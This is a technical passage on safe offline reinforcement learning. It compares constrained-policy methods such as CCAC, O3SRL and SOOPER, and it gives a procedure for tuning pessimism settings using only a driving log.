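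The classifier's cutoff of 0.5 can miss rare accidents. If an overtake has a 10% chance of a high-cost collision, its expected cost may exceed the budget, but a well-trained classifier scores it at about 0.1 and labels it as within budget. The critic can still learn the expected cost from the Bellman error, but the additional penalty does not apply.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues tested CCAC on nine running, circling and speed-limit tasks with budgets of 5 or 10. It met the limit on all nine, with an average normalised cost of 0.39. Its average reward was 0.91, where 1 is the reward of the best recorded trajectory within the budget. BC-Safe and CPQ both had an average reward of 0.66, at costs of 1.14 and 14.40. In a harder test, they deleted every trajectory below a certain cost and set the budget at half that cost. CCAC still reached a reward of 0.85 at a cost of 0.25, so it seems able to combine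 safe segments of unsafe trajectories. One trained policy also adapted when they doubled the budget halfway through an episode. Removing the generator and classifier increased cost substantially and lowered reward.

CCAC performed less well when Chemingui and colleagues reran the published code on eight Bullet tasks with a budget of 5, exceeding the budget on four. On BallCircle, its normalised cost averaged 10.19 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 17.65, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about 31 times the budget. In the original experiments, the cost on this task was zero at the same budget. On CarRun, the rerun produced a cost of 25 times the budget and a reward of 1.82, where 1 is the highest reward in the data, so at least one policy behaved unlike any recorded trajectory.

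The definition of over-budget samples may explain such failures. CCAC's reward critic uses the ordinary Bellman update without protection against extrapolation, and Guo, Zhou and colleagues rely on the raised cost estimates to keep the policy near the data. That works only if the generator produces the unfamiliar actions and the classifier labels them as costly. The researchers name these two components as a likely bottleneck when states and actions have many dimensions.

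### Finding the price without a cost estimate

Chemingui and colleagues change how the multiplier is updated and keep the critics unchanged. They argue that Lagrangian training is unstable offline because each update of the multiplier requires a new estimate of the policy's cost from recorded data. The estimation errors can build up from round to round, and training the policy fully for each new multiplier takes too long. Their method, O3SRL, treats the constrained problem as a repeated game. In each round, an ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy on the reward $r-\lambda(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa)$, where $\lambda$ is the current multiplier. A bandit algorithm, which learns which options are best from the results of those it has tried, then draws the next multiplier from a short list.

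The bandit searches for the Lagrange multiplier that minimizes the policy's combined value, which is the reward minus the multiplier times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the policy has a reward of 16 and a cost of 12, and the budget is 8. The combined value is 16 with a multiplier of 0 and $16-5\times4=-4$ with a multiplier of 5, so the bandit becomes more likely to choose 5. Once the policy has become cautious, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, the combined value is 10 with a multiplier of 0 and 30 with a multiplier of 5, so the bandit becomes more likely to choose 0.

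Each round lasts only ten gradient steps, so the policy barely changes before the algorithm draws the next penalty weight. The policy therefore probably responds to the average of recent weights, which would explain why a few candidate weights are enough. With only two, O3SRL met the limit on all six tasks in this test. Using five raised the reward on AntRun from 0.24 to 0.33 but changed the reward on each of the other tasks by at most 0.05.

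With a budget of 5 on the eight Bullet tasks, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task. Its average reward was 0.51, compared with 0.46 for BC-Safe. When Chemingui and colleagues raised the budget from 5 to 40 on four tasks, O3SRL's reward and cost rose on all four. On BallRun, for example, the reward rose from 0.25 to 0.53 and the cost from 0 to about 28. At the tightest budget, though, the policies used only 15% of it on average, so they could probably have earned more reward within the limit.

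The main experiments used TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that adds a behavior-cloning term to an ordinary actor-critic method. Replacing TD3+BC with implicit Q-learning kept the cost within the limit on all four circle tasks and lowered the reward by 0.03 to 0.08. A team with a working offline algorithm can therefore add O3SRL without building a new cost critic.

The bandit avoids a separate cost estimate, but it still has to estimate the combined value, and the theory assumes that this estimate is unbiased. The convergence theorem applies to the average of all the policies from training, but the practical version keeps only the last one.

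The highest penalty weight on the list also matters. Chemingui and colleagues argue that any upper limit would work, and they use 5. In the earlier example with two driving styles, aggressive driving has the higher combined reward at any weight below 6.25, so a list that ends at 5 could not make cautious driving the better choice. The list has to fit the scale of the rewards and costs. If the bandit almost always draws the highest weight, that is a sign that the list ends too soon.

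### Setting pessimism without trying the policy

Each of these methods still has a setting that controls how cautious the policy is. In most published experiments, researchers chose this setting partly by scoring policies in a simulator, which an operator with only a log can't do. Testing ten settings with twenty trips each would take 200 trips on real roads, some of them with unsafe policies.

The obvious substitute is to train with every setting and keep the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost within budget. This favours whichever setting underestimates cost the most, for the same reason that action A passed in the table of five actions. The settings need checks against recorded outcomes instead:

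| Setting | What it controls | Reason for more pessimism | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ's threshold $d$ (lower is stricter) | Which actions count as unfamiliar | The test passes a manoeuvre that the training data lacked | The test flags many recorded actions |
| CPQ's weight $\alpha$ | How far the estimated cost of flagged actions rises | Flagged actions pass the budget filter | Estimates for recorded actions rise above their recorded costs |
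| COptiDICE's $\epsilon$ | The margin for sampling error | The policy's reweighted cost on new trips exceeds the bound | The bound is far above the reweighted cost on new trips |
| Expectile $\xi$ for cost | The weight on costly recorded actions | State estimates are below the costs that followed | State estimates are far above them, even where driving was cautious |

A workable order is as follows.

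1. Split the log by trip into a large part for training, a part for tuning and a part for one final test. Splitting by step would put nearly identical records on both sides.

2. Check the cost critic without any pessimism on a policy whose cost is known, namely the drivers themselves. In the log with equal numbers of cautious and aggressive drivers, it should predict about 12 at the start of a trip. If it predicts 7, the critic needs repair, because an added margin would hide the error in some states and exaggerate the cost in others.

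3. Set $d$ at the 99th percentile of the scores on the tuning trips, so that it flags about 1% of recorded actions. Then retrain the familiarity test without one manoeuvre, such as all lane changes, and count how many lane changes it flags. If it misses most of them at every threshold that spares ordinary driving, the data need a better detector and not a lower $d$.

4. Raise $\alpha$ until nearly all flagged actions fail the filter, and stop when the estimates for recorded actions start to rise with it. In the one-state example, this leaves the range from about 0.054 to 0.083. If no value satisfies both conditions, restrict the policy more closely to the data, since the leak depends on how often the policy takes flagged actions.

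5. For COptiDICE, start with $\epsilon=1.35/n$, where $n$ is the number of trips and not of steps. For 2,000 trips this is about 0.0007. Then apply the trained weights to the tuning trips. If the reweighted cost there exceeds the bound from training, the search has exploited errors in the training data and $\epsilon$ should rise.

6. For an expectile critic, begin at 0.5, where the estimate should match the drivers' cost, and move up in steps of 0.1. Yang and colleagues tried only 0.6 and 0.7, so higher values have little evidence behind them.

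7. Among the settings that pass these checks, take the least pessimistic one whose policy has an upper cost estimate within budget on the tuning trips. Test that policy once on the final part. If it fails, those trips can't serve as an independent test again.

The last two parts of the log contain the drivers' trips rather than the new policy's, so estimating the policy's cost from them requires weights that account for how often it visits each state. No split of the log can test an action that the log doesn't contain. If the checks leave a range of acceptable settings, the choice should depend on the consequences of such an action. A policy that limits motor wear can use the permissive end of the range, while one that drives near pedestrians should use the strict end.

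### A sweep of the pessimism scale

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, varied the amount of pessimism directly. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, which may come from offline training, and then learns by acting in the environment. It hands control back to the cautious policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the budget. To compute that estimate, it charges

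$$c(s,a)+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$$

at each step, where $\sigma$ measures how much several learned models of the environment disagree about the next state.

On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within bounds, increasing $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ made the agent meet the constraint consistently, though it earned somewhat less reward than at lower values. This supports looking for the smallest amount of pessimism that keeps the policy safe, and suggests that moderately excessive pessimism need not greatly reduce reward.

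The result comes from a single task, and SOOPER, unlike offline methods, gathers new data, which reduces the disagreement between its models and shrinks the penalty. Suppose the penalty scale is 2 and the disagreement is 0.05 at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty adds 10 to the estimated cost, which already exceeds a budget of 8. Once new data have reduced the disagreement to a quarter of its initial value, the penalty adds only 2.5. With a fixed dataset it would stay at 10, so a scale that worked for SOOPER could make an offline policy far too cautious.

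The theory does not give a usable scale either. SOOPER's safety guarantee prescribes a scale that grows with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and with the number of state variables. With $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables and all other constants equal to 1, the scale is 297. A disagreement of 0.01 therefore adds about 3 to the estimated cost per step, while a budget of 8 allows only 0.08 per step.

If an operator can keep training a policy after deployment under a safeguard of this kind, starting too cautiously loses less reward. On a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three policies with different degrees of caution, and it reached near-optimal reward from all three while meeting the constraint. They also trained a starting policy offline on 25,000 recorded steps from a real remote-controlled race car, about ten minutes of driving. In five repetitions on the real car,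 SOOPER improved on that policy while staying within the cost limit. But the safeguard depends on the starting policy being safe, so that policy's cost has to pass the checks on the log first.
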